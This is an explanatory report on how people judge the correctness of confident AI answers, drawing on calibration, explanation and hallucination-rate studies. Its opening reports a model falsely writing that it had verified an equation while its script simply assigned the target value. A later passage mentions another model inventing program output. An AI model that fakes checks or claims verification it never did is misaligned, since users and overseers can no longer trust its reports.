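A script can run without testing anything. During internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known target value, and that the integral it was supposed to calculate had never produced that result. A log could have shown such a script running without errors and returning the expected number.

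A cipher check can fail in the same way if the program already contains the original phrase. Reading the code would reveal this, but a user who can't read code can change one letter of the encoded text and run the program again. A real decoder will return a different phrase, while a program that just prints FRIENDS will print it again.

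## How users read a confident answer

A user who never opens the tool log has to judge an answer by the way the model words it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can do this. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence and with the share of answers that were right. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure had three steps:

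1. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. The highest of these served as the model's internal confidence.
2. They told the model which option it had picked and asked it to explain the choice.
3. Participants read the question and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's probability.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. To measure GPT-4o mini's confidence, the researchers asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers.

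### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right. A reader who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the reader instead gives every right answer 95% and every wrong one 75%, the reader discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since half the answers are wrong and none gets less than 75%.

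To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each band. It is 0 for the reader who always says 50% and 0.40 for the other reader. To measure discrimination, they used the score Kumaran and colleagues used for their probe, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

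The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their discrimination scores.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

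People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. This difference was similar for all three models. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose accuracy people mostly overestimated, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the sample right, compared with 85% of the full set. People who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. But people also overestimated PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the sample and the full set.

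### Longer and surer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the responses and told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, whatever their internal confidence. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so neither the wording nor the length indicated whether the answer was right.

People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra words did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

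Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "not sure" where GPT-3.5's internal confidence was 65% or less. Discrimination rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and to 0.65 for PaLM 2. Calibration also improved for all three models, most of all for GPT-3.5, whose calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150.

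These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same ratings. But discrimination for GPT-3.5 was still better when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, at 0.649 compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

Knowing which answers to doubt did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Doubts about a cipher encoding are easier to act on, because the user can run it through a decoder.

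### When the model gives its reasons

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of supporting text on people who could follow a problem but probably not solve it. They gave high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each kind of text went to a separate group of 25 people. The published scores imply these rates:

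| What participants saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. People who read R1's full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who read arguments on both sides. Each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, too few to separate most of the figures for wrong answers. Still, it is fairly clear that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever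 they read. They accepted the fewest after reading arguments on both sides, so asking a model for the case against its own answer is worth trying.

### From "I am sure" to "I verified this"

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model saying it checked its answer. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without a sentence such as "I verified this", then count how many right and wrong answers they accepted in each case.

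In interviews reported in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), participants trusted an AI tool more when it had features for showing sources, double-checking and comparing results. One felt that tools without them "don't care whether the information is true or false". But these were features people could use, which is different from a bare claim in a reply.

A claimed check probably makes people more confident, though this is an inference. "I am sure" raised people's confidence even when it carried no information, and a claimed check also gives a reason for being sure. Describing the check also makes the reply longer, as o3's invented program output did, which may add to people's confidence. But a specific claim might prompt some users to ask for evidence.

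Displaying a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably make people check its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several kinds of display in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the model more often, with no sign that they got better at spotting errors. Marking it for relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

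### Text that the user cannot read

Encoded text is even harder for users to check. Most people can read only the reported decoding, and they already know what it should be. If it comes back as FRIENDS, they may feel that they have confirmed the result themselves.

Such a match may give a user little information. With the lenient checker from the earlier example, a user who trusted every match and distrusted every mismatch would have a discrimination score of 0.54, counting ties as half (0.5 + (0.98 − 0.90) ÷ 2), which is no better than people did with long explanations. With the strict checker, the same user would score 0.965.

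People also tend to check only when something looks wrong. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT. Some openly doubted its accuracy, but they rarely checked its work unless they could see a problem in the chart. A wrong encoding seldom causes such a visible problem.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could also search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

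Experience can make people more careful, but apparently only if they find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so most people could not rely on their own knowledge. For each person, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation, in which it could argue for either answer, tested the effect of that record.

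When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Someone who uses a model to encode a message is usually in the same position as the people without feedback. The conversation ends after the model says "it matches", and the user learns of a mistake only if the recipient decodes the message and mentions it.

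### Answering without knowing

Current models differ widely in how often they give an answer when they don't know it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

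The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026) and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

Both figures are shares of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a rate of 100%. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 63% right on an older version of the test. If its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also got 63% right, a rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

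For three other models, the October scores are enough to work out the full picture. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its rate of 50% and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
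| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

The last column matters most to someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. Argon does best there, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. The test covers factual recall, so it doesn't show how often these models would misreport a decoding. The rate also measures only whether a model answered, not how sure the answer sounded.

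### The cost of too much doubt

A more cautious model withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models aren't good enough at identifying their wrong answers. It estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to discard more than half of its right answers to reach 5%. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, the model would keep at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones. The trade-off was milder for the two Gemini models. For every hundred questions, Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones.

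Hedging lets a model warn the user without withholding the answer. But adding "I am not sure" to every answer doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither does adding "I am sure" to every answer. The matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis helped because the model expressed doubt about some answers and not others.

Users can also trust too little. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the answer rejected 39% of the correct answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers about documents were correct. An AI-written explanation made them accept more answers, while another aid, TopK, tended to make them accept too few. The researchers suggest that people may prefer to reject an answer when they can't fully check it.
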